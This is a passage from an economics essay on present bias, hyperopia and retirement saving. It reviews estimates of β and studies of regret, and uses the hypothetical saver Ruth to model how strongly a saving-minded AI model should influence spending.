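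Ruth picks the savings when she chooses a year ahead and the holiday when she chooses on the day, so the rule ranks neither above the other. She would choose the savings both times only if they were worth more than about 150 units, in which case she would save without a reminder from an assistant.

The rule is even less useful over long periods. In the β–δ model, an alternative counts as a clear improvement only if it is still better when β is applied again for every period of delay, rather than just once. If the periods are days and β is 0.95, satisfaction a month away counts for about a fifth of its full value, and satisfaction a year away for almost nothing. An assistant that followed the rule could still object when Ruth puts off her pension form for a few days at mounting cost, but it could hardly ever object to how little she pays into the pension.

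Bernheim and Rangel would let a planner disregard choices that a person makes while misreading her options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the road. By the same reasoning, an assistant could set aside Ruth's choice if she took the holiday believing that her employer pays twice as much into her pension as it does. If she knows the figures and still wants the holiday, this reasoning gives the assistant no grounds to set her choice aside.

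Ruth can't settle the matter either by saying which of her choices should count. If the assistant asks her in January, she will be far from the holiday, as she was when she made the plan, so she will probably favour the plan again. The same problem weakens the evidence from commitment devices, which defenders of a push toward saving rely on. When someone locks her savings away, we learn only the undisputed fact that she wanted to save at the time she locked them.

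If the periods are short, a planner using this framework can still get close to the long-run criterion by counting only the choices a person settles all at once and ignoring those she makes step by step. But the planner has to supply the rule about which choices count, because it does not follow from Ruth's choices.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden go further and doubt that there is a true preference to recover. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, information and self-control. The three authors think this assumes that each person has a perfectly rational agent inside them, whose choices are distorted by psychology. They imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is at the front of the counter, and a copy of Joe with a flawless memory, an enormous intellect and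 perfect willpower. The copy knows exactly what fruit does for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may not settle which matters more. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front.

They mention present bias only in passing, and they allow that a model of two competing selves may suit a drug user who keeps trying and failing to quit. However, an experiment they describe is also a problem for the long-run criterion. Workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later, and they picked unhealthy ones more often when choosing in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than when choosing just after lunch. All of them chose well in advance, so an assistant looking for the preference held before temptation would have found two different preferences, depending on when the workers chose. Ruth might likewise plan to save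 if asked in January, after an expensive December, and plan to travel if asked in a wet March.

On this view the assistant should do what Ruth asks and should not claim to know her better than she knows herself. It could still help where nobody disputes how the options rank. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake when it pays more than it needs to for the same electricity, since everyone can rank the tariffs by price. Moving Ruth's pension to an identical fund with lower fees would correct the same sort of mistake, and it requires no theory about which Ruth is the real one.

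Some philosophers think the search for better-informed preferences survives the criticism. *The Econ within or the Econ above* contains a defence that doesn't assume an inner agent and relies on structural rationality, roughly the demand that a person's attitudes fit together. On this view, an assistant could point out that Ruth's spending conflicts with her stated wish to retire at sixty. She could resolve the conflict by spending less or by giving up the wish.

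The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, whose book *Escaping Paternalism* appeared in 2020, base their argument on a similar gap. An observer can tell from inconsistent preferences that at least one of them must change, but not which one. Ruth would be consistent if she always discounted at δ, in which case she would save. She would be just as consistent if she discounted every year at the rate she now applies to the first one, 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. She would then value the holiday at 66.5 and the savings at 57.5 a year ahead, and at 100 and 86.5 on the day, so she would plan to take the holiday and then take it.

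Rizzo and Whitman also argue that planners rarely know enough to correct a bias even if they have chosen the right standard, partly because people already correct themselves. Ruth may know that she overspends and have set up a transfer that moves 100 dollars out of reach every payday. An assistant that ignores the transfer and offsets her full bias would correct for it a second time.

These objections make it harder to justify overruling Ruth, especially when she understands her options and changes her mind anyway, but none of them proves that she is right to take the holiday. In other cases, the long-run criterion is a reasonable working standard, as long as nobody mistakes it for an empirical finding.

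### How large present bias is

By that standard, the size of the mistake depends on β. Economists have measured β in experiments and inferred it from household finances, and their estimates range from 0.5 to nearly 1.

Many of the experiments use a method called the convex time budget. The experimenter gives a person a sum to divide between two dates, and money left for the later date earns interest. In some questions the earlier date is today, and in others both dates are in the future. If a person takes more on the earlier date when it is today than when it is in the future, the difference is a sign of present bias. By varying the interest rate and the dates, researchers can use one set of answers to estimate β, δ and how quickly the satisfaction from additional money falls as amounts grow.

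Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. About three-quarters of the estimates for whole groups were below 1. The average was about 0.95 with a method that allows for several estimates coming from the same study, and 0.99 with one that only gives more precise estimates more weight. β was close to 1 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for unpleasant work, which people had to do on the date they chose.

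Researchers who expect to find present bias may not publish results that show none. Imai and colleagues checked for this in their meta-analysis by comparing precise and imprecise studies, which should agree on average if all results are reported. The imprecise studies showed more present bias, which points to modest selective reporting. After correcting for it, the team estimated β for effort at 0.90 to 0.93. The estimate depends on the correction, however, and *Temptation* (2024) gives the range from the same meta-analysis as 0.90 to 0.99.

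Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021) included more than one experimental method in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, which covered 62 papers and found an average β for money of 0.82, or 0.87 after correcting for selective reporting. Their larger study, *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, covers 86 studies and gives a corrected average of 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). The average for other rewards is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias for effort falls between present bias for money and for things people consume.

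The lowest figure comes from household finances. In *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle* (2007; final version published in a journal in 2026), Laibson, Lee and colleagues started from the observation that many American households build up wealth for later life while carrying credit card debt from month to month. A single discount rate would not produce both behaviors, because someone with a high rate would run up the debt but not the wealth, and someone with a low rate would do the reverse.

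The researchers simulated whole lifetimes, with uncertain earnings, children, Social Security, credit cards, and assets that are hard to sell. They looked for the preferences that best reproduced 16 facts about real households (four measures of debt and wealth in each of four age groups). The best match was a β of 0.50 and a δ of 0.99. Someone with these preferences values 100 units now as much as about 202 next year, but values 100 units next year only as much as 101 the year after.

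The table applies these averages to Ruth's holiday, which is worth 100, and keeps δ at 0.95 throughout.

| Source of the estimate | β | Value she puts on the savings on the day | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues, money, before correction | 0.98 | 121 | Saves |
| *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, money | 0.938 | 116 | Saves |
| Imai and colleagues, effort, corrected | 0.90 to 0.93 | 111 to 115 | Saves |
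| *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, other rewards | 0.750 | 93 | Holiday |
| Laibson and colleagues, household finances | 0.50 | 62 | Holiday |

Her choice flips at a β of about 0.81, which lies inside the confidence interval for rewards other than money. So we can't tell from the experiments whether an average person in her position would keep to the plan.

### Why the estimates disagree

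Much of the difference between money and other rewards arises because people do not consume money when they receive it. If an experimenter offers Ruth 20 dollars today or 22 next month, she can take the 22 and pay for tonight's dinner out of her current account. Her answer then depends on interest rates and how much cash she has, and is weak evidence of how much she prefers enjoyment now. But if she agrees to an hour of dull typing today, she cannot shift the unpleasantness to another day.

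Delays of a few hours also matter. In the money studies that Imai and colleagues collected, estimates of present bias were higher when participants got the "immediate" payment by the end of the session than when they got it by the end of the day. One of the effort studies they discuss found that a few hours' delay reduced present bias substantially. Present bias seems to arise when the reward is almost immediate, which is one reason to expect more of it when people browse a holiday website than when they read a pension statement.

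Cheung and colleagues found stronger present bias among adults in general than among university students. Much of the research relies on students at leading universities, who may have few problems with self-control.

The low figure from household finances reflects real spending over a lifetime, which is closest to what an assistant would influence. But the estimate depends on a simulation, and anything that keeps a household in debt but is missing from the model will look like present bias. For example, a family that carries a card balance because it is confused about the interest will be counted as impatient. The estimate has also changed as the model has changed. In an early version, Tobacman, Laibson and Repetto reported a short-term discount rate of 40% a year and a long-term rate of 4.3%, which imply a β of about 0.70. A 2024 version gives 0.53.

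Any attempt to estimate β from real decisions must also separate it from δ, which is difficult. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) covers methods for recovering both discount factors from such data. Its main caution is that researchers can estimate the product of β and δ precisely, but each factor much less so. Most decisions trade something now for something later, and in that comparison β and δ always appear multiplied together.

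By the long-run criterion, whether Ruth should save depends on how her discounting divides between β and δ. On the day, she weighs next year's satisfaction at 0.665 of today's, which fits both β = 0.7 with δ = 0.95 and β = 0.95 with δ = 0.7. In the first case, the savings are worth 0.95 × 130 = 123.5 by that criterion, so she should save. In the second, they are worth 0.7 × 130 = 91, so she should go to the beach. An assistant that saw only what she did on the day could not distinguish the two cases. It would have to ask her in advance, or watch how she trades off two future dates.

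### Whether households save enough for old age

Measures of saving usually leave β aside and compare what people have with what they ought to have. The comparison depends on the benchmark.

The most favourable well-known result for the United States comes from a 2006 paper by John Karl Scholz, Ananth Seshadri and Surachai Khitatrakun. They took a national sample of households nearing retirement in 1992 and calculated how much wealth each should have had under the life-cycle model, in which a person spreads spending over a lifetime to keep living standards steady. The calculation used each household's own earnings history and allowed for taxes, medical costs, pensions and the chance of dying early. Fewer than 20% of households had less than their target, and the shortfalls were generally small.

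The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College instead looks at whether working-age households will be able to maintain their standard of living once they retire. Using data from 2022, it estimated that 39% are at risk of falling short. The two results differ partly because they cover different generations, and many people who were in their fifties in 1992 had traditional pensions that their children do not have. They also differ because the life-cycle model allows for parents cutting their spending when the children leave home, and for people planning to spend less in their eighties because they may not live that long. A household that follows such a plan can look unprepared to someone who expects spending to hold steady until death.

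In its household survey for 2024, the US Federal Reserve asked adults who had not retired whether their retirement saving was on track. About 35% thought it was, and some of the others were unsure. The answers reflect how worried people are as much as how wealthy they are.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions compares projected retirement income with a target share of earlier earnings, from 80% for the lowest earners to 50% for the highest. In 2025 it estimated that 43% of working-age people, about 14.6 million, were on course to miss the target. On this measure, undersaving is more common among higher earners, because the state pension replaces most of a low wage but only a small part of a high one.

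Estimates of the share of people who save too little range from under a fifth to well over a third, but few of them conflict once you account for the benchmark each one uses. None of them measures present bias. A household may miss an income-replacement target because it chose to spend more while its children were small, and a present-biased household may meet the target because its employer automatically put money away for it.

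The household-finance estimate suggests how people can have strong present bias and still build adequate wealth. People with a β of 0.5 and a δ of 0.99 care a great deal about the distant future, so they value a house or a pension that they cannot easily draw on. Their bias shows up in how they handle money they can reach. They need help paying off credit card debt, not a general push to save more. An empowerment-maximizing assistant would probably give that help, since interest payments reduce later options, but it would keep pushing them to save after the debt was gone.

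### Other reasons for saving little

Some people save little because they don't have much money. In the life-cycle model, someone whose state pension will replace most of her wage should save hardly anything, and a trainee doctor should wait to save until her salary rises. A household that needs a new boiler in December gets far more from 500 dollars now than from a slightly larger sum later, so it would spend the money even with steady discounting and a β of 1.

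Under the empowerment objective, the assistant presses people with the least money hardest to save, although their low saving is the most likely to be sensible. Each extra token adds fewer bits than the one before, so saving a token raises the objective more when Ruth has one than when she has thirty.

Mistrust can also keep people from saving, and in one form it looks exactly like present bias, though not in the following case. Suppose Ruth has no present bias but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that her savings provider will fail and she will get nothing. A year ahead she values the savings at 93.9 and the holiday at 95, and on the day she values them at 98.8 and 100. She prefers the holiday both times, so her preference does not reverse.

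Now suppose she doubts anything promised for later, including travel, and again puts the risk at one in five. A year ahead, this doubt lowers the holiday's value to 76 and leaves the savings at 93.9, so she plans to save. On the day, the holiday is certain and worth 100, while the savings are worth 98.8, so she goes. An economist would record a reversal and estimate her β at 0.8, though she changed her choice only because she has learned from experience that promises sometimes fall through.

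Many experimenters guard against this problem by handing out their business cards, so that participants can chase a missing payment. They also pay the participation fee in two instalments, one on each date, so that collecting money later is no more trouble than collecting it sooner. Imai and colleagues regard distrust and inconvenience as minor factors in experiments run this way. A household assistant would have no such controls, and some of the people it met would have lost their pensions when their last employer failed.

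Inattention can also lead people to save little. Someone who has never thought about her contribution rate has not decided that the present matters more, but in the records she looks just like naive Ruth with her unfinished pension form. A reminder may be enough for the inattentive woman, whereas Ruth needs a shorter form. An assistant could provide both without needing to know which woman it was helping or to want her to have more money. It would be a mistake to treat either woman's low contribution as evidence that she discounts the future heavily.

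### Work put off and courses left unfinished

The clearest experimental evidence on procrastination comes from a 2015 study by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger. They had students at Berkeley divide dull computer tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates. The students chose once in advance and again when the earlier date arrived, and the second time they assigned about 9% fewer tasks to that date. The students showed very little present bias in similar choices about money.

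The researchers also offered a commitment device that made students more likely to have to stick to their first allocation. A little over half wanted it if it was free, and those who had shown more present bias were more likely to want it. Few would pay more than a trivial amount for it. This link between present bias and wanting the device is some of the better support for the long-run criterion, since at least some of these students recognised their later choice as the one to guard against. However, the reversal was modest, and the chores were over within weeks.

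Education has the same structure, with the effort up front and the benefit years later. Suppose the last year of an evening course will take Ruth 60 units of effort, and the qualification will be worth 80 a year later. In the β–δ model, with β at 0.7 and δ at 0.95, she expects to finish when she enrols, because from a year ahead the effort weighs 39.9 and the qualification 50.5. When the last year comes, she compares an effort of 60 with a benefit of 53.2, and drops out. A person who discounts steadily by a factor of 0.7 a year would value the qualification at 56, less than the effort, and would never have planned to finish. So the model predicts present bias among people who leave a course after doing most of the work and regret it, and plain impatience among people who never start.

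In 2015, Brian Cadena and Benjamin Keys looked for this pattern in an American survey that had followed a group of young people since 1979. The interviewers had noted which respondents seemed impatient or restless. Those respondents got less education and were more likely to drop out partway through a degree. Over time they earned about 13% less than the others and expressed more regret about how things had turned out.

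The dropping out and the regret fit present bias better than steady impatience. But a restless teenager may also have trouble at home, dislike school or need a job, and the interviewer's remark is not enough to tell these explanations apart. The survey did not measure β, so the 13% is a rough upper limit on what an assistant could recover by correcting present bias alone.

More recently, Cheung, Tymula and Wang measured the bias directly in an experiment over time with 697 high school students from low-income families in China. The students chose between sooner and later amounts of money and of healthy and unhealthy food. They took 4.2% more food and 7% more money on the sooner date when they chose on that day than when they chose in advance. The measure of present bias helped predict their school results, drinking and smoking, and choices about money predicted these better than choices about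 food.

This differs from the near-absence of bias about money among Berkeley students, and the researchers suggest that income may explain the difference, since earlier samples were better off. It also fits the point about banking a payment, because a teenager with no savings spends the money when she gets it. As with the American survey, the link to school results is a correlation. Impatience could lead to poor results, but poor results could also make the future seem less worth waiting for.

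An empowerment-maximizing assistant would help Ruth most in the last year of her course, when she is about to drop out despite having planned to finish.

### How much people differ

An average β of 0.9 can describe very different populations. If everyone has a β of 0.9, everyone in Ruth's position values the savings on the day at 111 and keeps to the plan. If half have a β of 0.8 and the other half have no present bias, the average is the same, but those with a β of 0.8 value the savings at 98.8 and take the holiday.

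Estimates of present bias vary widely. In the first count by Cheung and colleagues, 57% of the estimates of β for money showed significant present bias, 36% were statistically indistinguishable from 1, and 7% were significantly above it. Most of these are group averages, which hide much of the difference between individuals. Imai and colleagues found signs that children are more present-biased than students and adults, though the result depended on what else they controlled for. They also found wide differences between studies that used the same method. A designer therefore cannot infer a user's β from her age and occupation.

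Economists who estimate the model person by person usually allow for a β above 1, which is not just noise in the data. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) uses the standard name for it, future bias. Someone with this bias reverses her plans in the opposite direction from someone with present bias. Suppose Ruth's sister Miriam has a β of 1.1 and is choosing between a holiday worth 130 units and the same savings. A year ahead, she prefers the holiday. On the day, she values the savings at 1.1 × 123.5, or about 136, and cancels the trip. By the long-run criterion, cancelling is a mistake, and an assistant that favours saving would have told her to cancel.

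## Whether many people already put off enjoyment too long

Miriam cancelled one trip. If she cancels every trip, she has what consumer researchers call hyperopia, after the medical term for long-sightedness: a lasting tendency to put off enjoyment too long. Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson brought the term into the field in 2002 with studies of people who knew they found it hard to treat themselves. Some of these people chose a luxury prize over cash of equal or greater value because, they explained, they would only have spent the cash on necessities. They were using the prize to commit themselves to pleasure. They committed to the indulgence when the reward was some way off, but went back on the decision when it was close, as Miriam did.

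Kivetz and Keinan (2006), in *Repenting Hyperopia*, argue that people regret an indulgence soon after it but later stop minding, while their regret over a pleasure they passed up grows over the years.

### How regret changes with time

In the manuscript of that paper, Keinan and Kivetz describe asking 31 travellers at an airport and 32 visitors to a city park to remember having to choose between work and pleasure. Some recalled a choice from the previous week and others one at least five years old. Within each group, some recalled choosing work and others choosing pleasure. Everyone rated their present feelings from 1 to 7.

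| Present feeling | Choice made last week | Choice made at least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Regret at having chosen work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Regret at having chosen pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Sense of missing out, after choosing work | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Guilt, after choosing pleasure | 3.4 | 1.7 |

The ratings move in the direction the theory predicts. But even the highest regret score, 3.4, is below the middle of the scale, and each figure is based on about 16 people.

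Keinan and Kivetz also didn't follow anyone's regret over the years. They compared different people remembering different events, and memory is selective. A person asked to name a choice from last week will probably name an ordinary evening. If she has to go back five years, she can only name one she still remembers, and she remembers an evening at the office when it made her miss a friend's party. Some of the growth in regret may come from people forgetting the evenings when working didn't make them miss anything.

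A study of winter breaks avoids part of this problem, because everyone recalled the same kind of event. Keinan and Kivetz asked 69 students about the break that had ended a week earlier or the one the year before. Students thinking about last week's break mostly wished they had studied, worked and saved more, and those thinking about last year's wished they had travelled and spent more. The students also rated their regret on a scale from 1 (too little self-control) to 7 (too much). The average was 3.6 for last week's break and 4.2 for last year's, so the students looking back a year were close to the neutral midpoint of 4.

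Another 24 people, at their 40-year class reunion, leaned further towards regretting too much self-control. They may well be right, but people who attend a 40-year reunion have probably done fairly well, and it is easier to wish you had studied less once you know how things turned out.

Other parts of the research used imagined choices. Keinan and Kivetz asked train travellers to suppose they had picked either chocolate cake or a fruit salad. If the choice had been yesterday, 33% thought they would regret the salad more, and if it had been five years ago, 70% did. It seems unlikely that anyone would regret a fruit salad for five years, so the answers more likely reflect a general opinion that people should sometimes indulge themselves.

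### From regret to what people buy

Keinan and Kivetz (2008), in *Remedying Hyperopia*, tested whether thinking about distant regret changes what people do. They offered 122 students a lottery entry for either a 30-dollar drugstore voucher or a year's subscription to a nightlife magazine. Among students who first had to predict which prize they would regret more in ten years, 68% chose the magazine, compared with 34% of those who predicted their regret for the next day and 40% of those who made no prediction. This suggests that people think about the short term unless something prompts them to do otherwise.

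The researchers also tested this on real shopping. On a bus to a mall, 57 university employees and students considered which they would regret buying, an expensive piece of clothing they loved or a cheaper, equally useful one. Some thought one day ahead and others ten years ahead. They listed their purchases on the way home, and two judges who did not know the study's purpose classed 22% of the items as pleasurable in the ten-year group and 5% in the one-day group. Before a Thanksgiving weekend, 74 students did a similar exercise. Those who imagined looking back from 40 years in the future spent 134 dollars on average, against 93 dollars for those who imagined the following week, but this gap could easily be chance in so small a sample.

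All these experiments are small. In the lottery, with about 30 students per group, the true difference between the ten-year and one-day groups could be anywhere from about 10 to 57 percentage points. The significance tests are also one-sided, so they count only differences in the predicted direction and reach significance more easily. Another group of students recalled choosing work over fun, then picked either 5 dollars or four Swiss truffles as a reward. Twelve of the 18 who recalled a choice from at least five years earlier took the truffles, compared with 8 of the 21 who recalled one from the previous week. That difference would fall just short of the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test.

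An independent attempt to repeat the lottery gave a weaker result. Kastner (2014), in *Let Your Older Self Decide*, a thesis at the University of Vienna, ran it online with a concert voucher in place of the magazine, because a year-long subscription might have made people think further ahead. People who predicted their regret ten years ahead chose the concert more often than those who made no prediction, but not significantly more often than those who predicted it one day ahead, which is the comparison the theory most depends on. Kastner kept only 81 of 145 online participants and dropped a separate laboratory sample because its data looked inconsistent, so the study gives only modest support.

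Even a perfect replication would leave it unclear what the students had been doing wrong. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2020), in *Exerting Self-Control ≠ Sacrificing Pleasure*, argue that a person fails at self-control when she breaks one of her own long-term goals, not just when she chooses something pleasant over something useful. A student may take the drugstore voucher because she needs shampoo, without breaking any long-term goal.

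### Whether late regret is a better judge than early guilt

Kivetz and Keinan think people often put off enjoyment too long. Skipping one holiday seems harmless because a person can go next summer, but she can reason the same way every year. She sees that she has skipped them all only when she looks back over many years. They argue that in the moment people follow rules about thrift and feel guilty when they break them, and that this guilt fades because it had little to do with how good the holiday was.

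They limit the claim to cases where the right choice is unclear. Someone who oversleeps, or smokes for decades, may go on regretting it. Keinan's test can also favor work over enjoyment. In Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed*, she says that if you expect to wish in ten years that you had finished a project on time, finishing it is probably right.

But late regret is biased too. At sixty, Ruth will remember the trip to Portugal she never took. She will not remember the overdraft she avoided by staying at home, and she will hardly notice how much the money added to her pension. When people look back, they overlook what the indulgence would have cost, just as early guilt makes them overlook its value.

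People's regrets also depend on what they are short of when someone asks. Axel Börsch-Supan and three colleagues surveyed Americans aged 60 to 79 for a 2018 paper on saving, and close to 60% wished they had saved more when they were younger. This is also late regret, but it points the opposite way from the alumni's. The alumni were judging a few weeks of their youth, while the survey respondents were judging decades of saving at an age when many needed the money.

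The timing of regret is less settled than the theory requires. Chun, Park and Thomas (2019), in *Cold Anticipated Regret vs. Hot Experienced Regret*, found that people regretted unhealthy food less just after eating it than they had expected to, and less than they did later. The researchers think people defend themselves against the bad feeling while it is fresh. The evidence has also weakened for an older finding that people come to regret what they did not do more than what they did. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, lists a 2022 attempt as mixed, with smaller effects in three studies and none in another.

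Regret may also miss the people who defer most. Keinan suspects that some overachievers have lost the ability to enjoy leisure, and they would report little regret on her scales. Late regret seems a fair guide to experiences that a person can't have later, such as travelling with a friend before the friend dies, but a poor guide to how much she should have saved overall. Always preferring late regret would mean choosing Ruth's later self over her other selves. The long-run criterion also chooses one self over the others, but a different one.

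### Evidence that does not depend on regret

In a 2008 paper, Scott Rick, Cynthia Cryder and George Loewenstein described tightwads, who find paying so painful that they spend less than they think they should, and spendthrifts, who feel too little pain and spend more than they think they should. Of the more than 13,000 people who answered their questionnaire about how paying feels, about a quarter were tightwads and about 15% were spendthrifts. The respondents were volunteers, many of them newspaper readers, so these are not shares of the population.

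Tightwads find spending painful, whereas frugal people enjoy saving. Rick and his colleagues asked whether people would pay 5 dollars to have a free set of DVDs delivered overnight. Tightwads were more willing when the question called it "a small $5 fee", but the wording made little difference to spendthrifts. One word would be unlikely to matter if the tightwads had weighed the money against their plans. An assistant that warned a tightwad about the options she was giving up would add to the pain that already stops her from spending. Disciplined savers may not feel this pain. Haws and Poynor (2008), in *Seize the Day! Encouraging Indulgence for the Hyperopic Consumer*, likewise found with their own questionnaire that hyperopia and strong self-control are distinct traits.

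People can also work for more than they can use. In a 2013 experiment on what they called overearning, Christopher Hsee and colleagues let people listen to pleasant music for five minutes or interrupt it with harsh noise to earn chocolates. They then had five minutes to eat the chocolates and could not take any home. People paid at a high rate earned about 11 each on average and ate about 4. People paid at a low rate put up with roughly as much noise, which suggests that both groups stopped when they were tired of the noise, whether or not they had enough chocolate. When the researchers capped the earnings, people were happier.

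Uneaten chocolates were worthless at the end of the session, whereas unspent money can still pay for a nurse or go to a daughter. Even so, an empowerment-maximizing assistant could not set the missing cap, because it would count every additional chocolate as another option.

Hsee has since argued that people are neither generally short-sighted nor generally far-sighted. In *Future–present relationship insensitivity* (2023), Wei and Hsee asked people to choose 12 pictures to look at, one by one, each either a flower or a cockroach. A second set followed with the proportions reversed, so choosing more flowers meant seeing a larger share of cockroaches later. The second set had 36 pictures in one round and 4 in the other. To see the most flowers overall, a person should choose 12 cockroaches before the long set and 12 flowers before the short one.

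Participants took about 3 flowers before the long set, where the best number was none, and about 7 before the short set, where it was 12, so they enjoyed themselves too much in the first case and too little in the second. Wei and Hsee made other participants follow the best plan and asked everyone to rate how they felt after each picture. Those on the best plan had higher total ratings in both rounds, 183 against 167 and 61 against 53.

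In a later version, people divided their time between funny or beautiful videos and an unpleasant sorting task. They spent about a third of the first stretch on videos when the second stretch was longer, and slightly less than a third when it was shorter. In both cases they seem to have relied on a fixed idea of how much fun was reasonable.

The design exaggerates the error somewhat. The best plan always lay at one end of the range, so any slip or taste for variety counted as too much pleasure in one round and too little in the other. Wei and Hsee removed the all-or-nothing choices in one experiment, but the best plan was still the most extreme one left. The design does not as easily explain why people who followed the best plan were happier. In another experiment, prompting people to think about the two stretches for ten seconds moved them closer to the best plan in both conditions.

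If people keep the same spending habits throughout life, Ruth's moderate spending could be too much at thirty, when she has decades to provide for, and too little at seventy-five. A steady push toward saving would help her at thirty but worsen her underspending at seventy-five.

Retirees' spending offers some evidence that people put off enjoyment too long. David Blanchett and Michael Finke estimated in 2025 that American couples aged 65 and over with at least $100,000 in savings withdraw about 2% of it a year, roughly half of what a common rule of thumb treats as safe. Many have good reasons to hold back, such as the cost of a nursing home, the chance of living to a hundred or a wish to leave money to their children. Blanchett also works for an investment firm whose parent company sells annuities, which turn savings into a guaranteed income, so the firm has an interest in showing that retirees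 spend too little. Still, a couple who die at ninety with most of their savings intact, and who never meant to leave an inheritance, could have enjoyed more of the money.

### When present bias is what delays the pleasure

Ruth may have left her holiday money unused only because she kept putting off the booking, though on a bank statement that could look like hyperopia. Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy showed in 2010 that people procrastinate over pleasant things too. They gave people certificates for a treat at a pastry shop, valid for either three weeks or two months. People with the longer deadline were more confident that they would use the certificate, but 6% of them did, compared with 31% of those with three weeks. Each group had only about 30 people, though the gap is large. Shu and Gneezy also found that residents of a city often see fewer of its famous sights in their first year than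 tourists see in a couple of weeks.

The two-month certificate scores at least as high on the empowerment measure as the three-week one, because its owner can do everything the other person can and has five more weeks to do it. But people with the three-week certificate ate more pastries.

Present bias can delay a holiday just as it delayed Ruth's pension form. Suppose an evening of comparing flights to Portugal takes her 20 units of effort, and each week of delay lowers the trip's value by 2 units because fares rise. Booking next week feels to her like a burden of only 0.7 × (20 + 2) = 15.4 units, so she puts it off. Without present bias, she would compare 20 with 22 and book tonight.

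A slight present bias is enough to keep Ruth from booking. She would book only with a β above about 0.91, which is close to the average that Imai and colleagues estimated for effort.

A push toward accumulation would not address the cause of her delay, which was the evening she would have to spend comparing fares. If an assistant found the flights and she only had to confirm them, the effort might fall from 20 units to 2. Waiting a week would then seem as bad as 0.7 × (2 + 2) = 2.8 units of effort, compared with 2 for booking now, so she would book at once. But an empowerment-maximizing assistant has much less reason to look up flights than to fill in a pension form.

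## How strong a push toward saving would be right

Ruth may well spend too much at thirty, and an assistant that favours saving could then help her, depending on how hard it pushes and whether it ever eases off. A push worth 37 units was enough to correct her single choice about the holiday, but spending over a lifetime involves a series of choices, and the right push changes as she has less time left.

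### Ninety units over three periods

The example in this part is hypothetical. Ruth has 90 units of money to spend over three periods. The money earns no interest, she has no other income, and anything left at the end is worth nothing to her. Her satisfaction in each period is the logarithm of what she spends, so a 10% rise in spending adds the same satisfaction whether she is spending 20 units or 40. Her discount factor, δ, is 1, so without present bias she would care equally about all three periods and spend 30 units in each.

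With a β of 0.7, she gives the current period a weight of 1 and each later period a weight of 0.7. Because her satisfaction is logarithmic, she divides her money in proportion to those weights, so she spends 90 / (1 + 0.7 + 0.7) = 37.5 in the first period. Of the remaining 52.5, she spends 52.5 / 1.7 = 30.9 in the second period and 21.6 in the last. A steady 29.25 a period would have satisfied her just as well, and an even split would have given her 30, so her bias costs her about 2.5% of her spending. The other losses in this example use the same measure.

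Now suppose Ruth has an assistant that gives enjoyment no value and would rather she spent nothing. If the assistant's influence is w, a number from 0 to 1, and she does not push back, she spends (1 − w) times what she would have chosen on her own.

With T periods left and M units of money, Ruth's own choice is M / (1 + β(T − 1)), while the best choice is M / T. The assistant gets her to the best choice if

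(1 − w) × M / (1 + β(T − 1)) = M / T, which gives w = (1 − β)(T − 1) / T

So the right influence is 0.20 with three periods left, 0.15 with two and 0 in the last. In the formula, (1 − β) is the size of her bias. The other factor, (T − 1) / T, is the share of her remaining time that lies in the future, which is the part she undervalues. In the last period she has no future left to undervalue, so any push toward saving is a mistake.

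An assistant that maximizes empowerment has no reason to settle on these numbers. Suppose its influence starts at 0.20, which happens to be right at that point, and stays there. The table shows what Ruth spends if the push stops before the last period and if it never stops. It also shows how the push that stops would affect someone with no bias.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Left over | Loss |
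|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (β = 0.7), no push | 37.5 | 30.9 | 21.6 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Ruth, push of 0.20 that stops in time | 30 | 28.2 | 31.8 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Ruth, push of 0.20 that never stops | 30 | 28.2 | 25.4 | 6.4 | 7.3% |
| No bias (β = 1), push of 0.20 that stops in time | 24 | 26.4 | 39.6 | 0 | 2.4% |

A push toward saving that stops in time removes nearly all of Ruth's loss from present bias, but one that never stops causes a loss about three times as large as the original. The assistant would stop by itself only if it knew which period was her last.

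The person with no bias loses 2.4%, almost exactly what Ruth gains. Pushing everyone equally therefore does more good than harm on average only if at least about half of the assistant's users are as biased as Ruth.

### How far the result depends on the numbers

The next table keeps the push at 0.20 and changes the person.

| β | Right influence at the start | Loss with no push | Loss if the push stops in time | Loss if it never stops |
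|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 9.1% | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2.5% | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.4% | 9.4% |
| 1.1 | −0.07 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 10.5% |

Even a push that stops in time helps only people whose β is below about 0.82. Someone with a β of 0.9, close to the average in experiments on unpleasant work, loses about six times as much with the push as without it. The last row shows Miriam, who needs some encouragement to spend.

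If the assistant's influence is 0.10 and stops in time, Ruth's loss falls from 2.5% to 0.5%, while the person with no bias loses 0.6%. Halving the push to this level keeps more than four-fifths of the benefit to Ruth and cuts the other person's loss by three-quarters. A push of 0.10 therefore helps on average if more than about 23% of users are as biased as Ruth.

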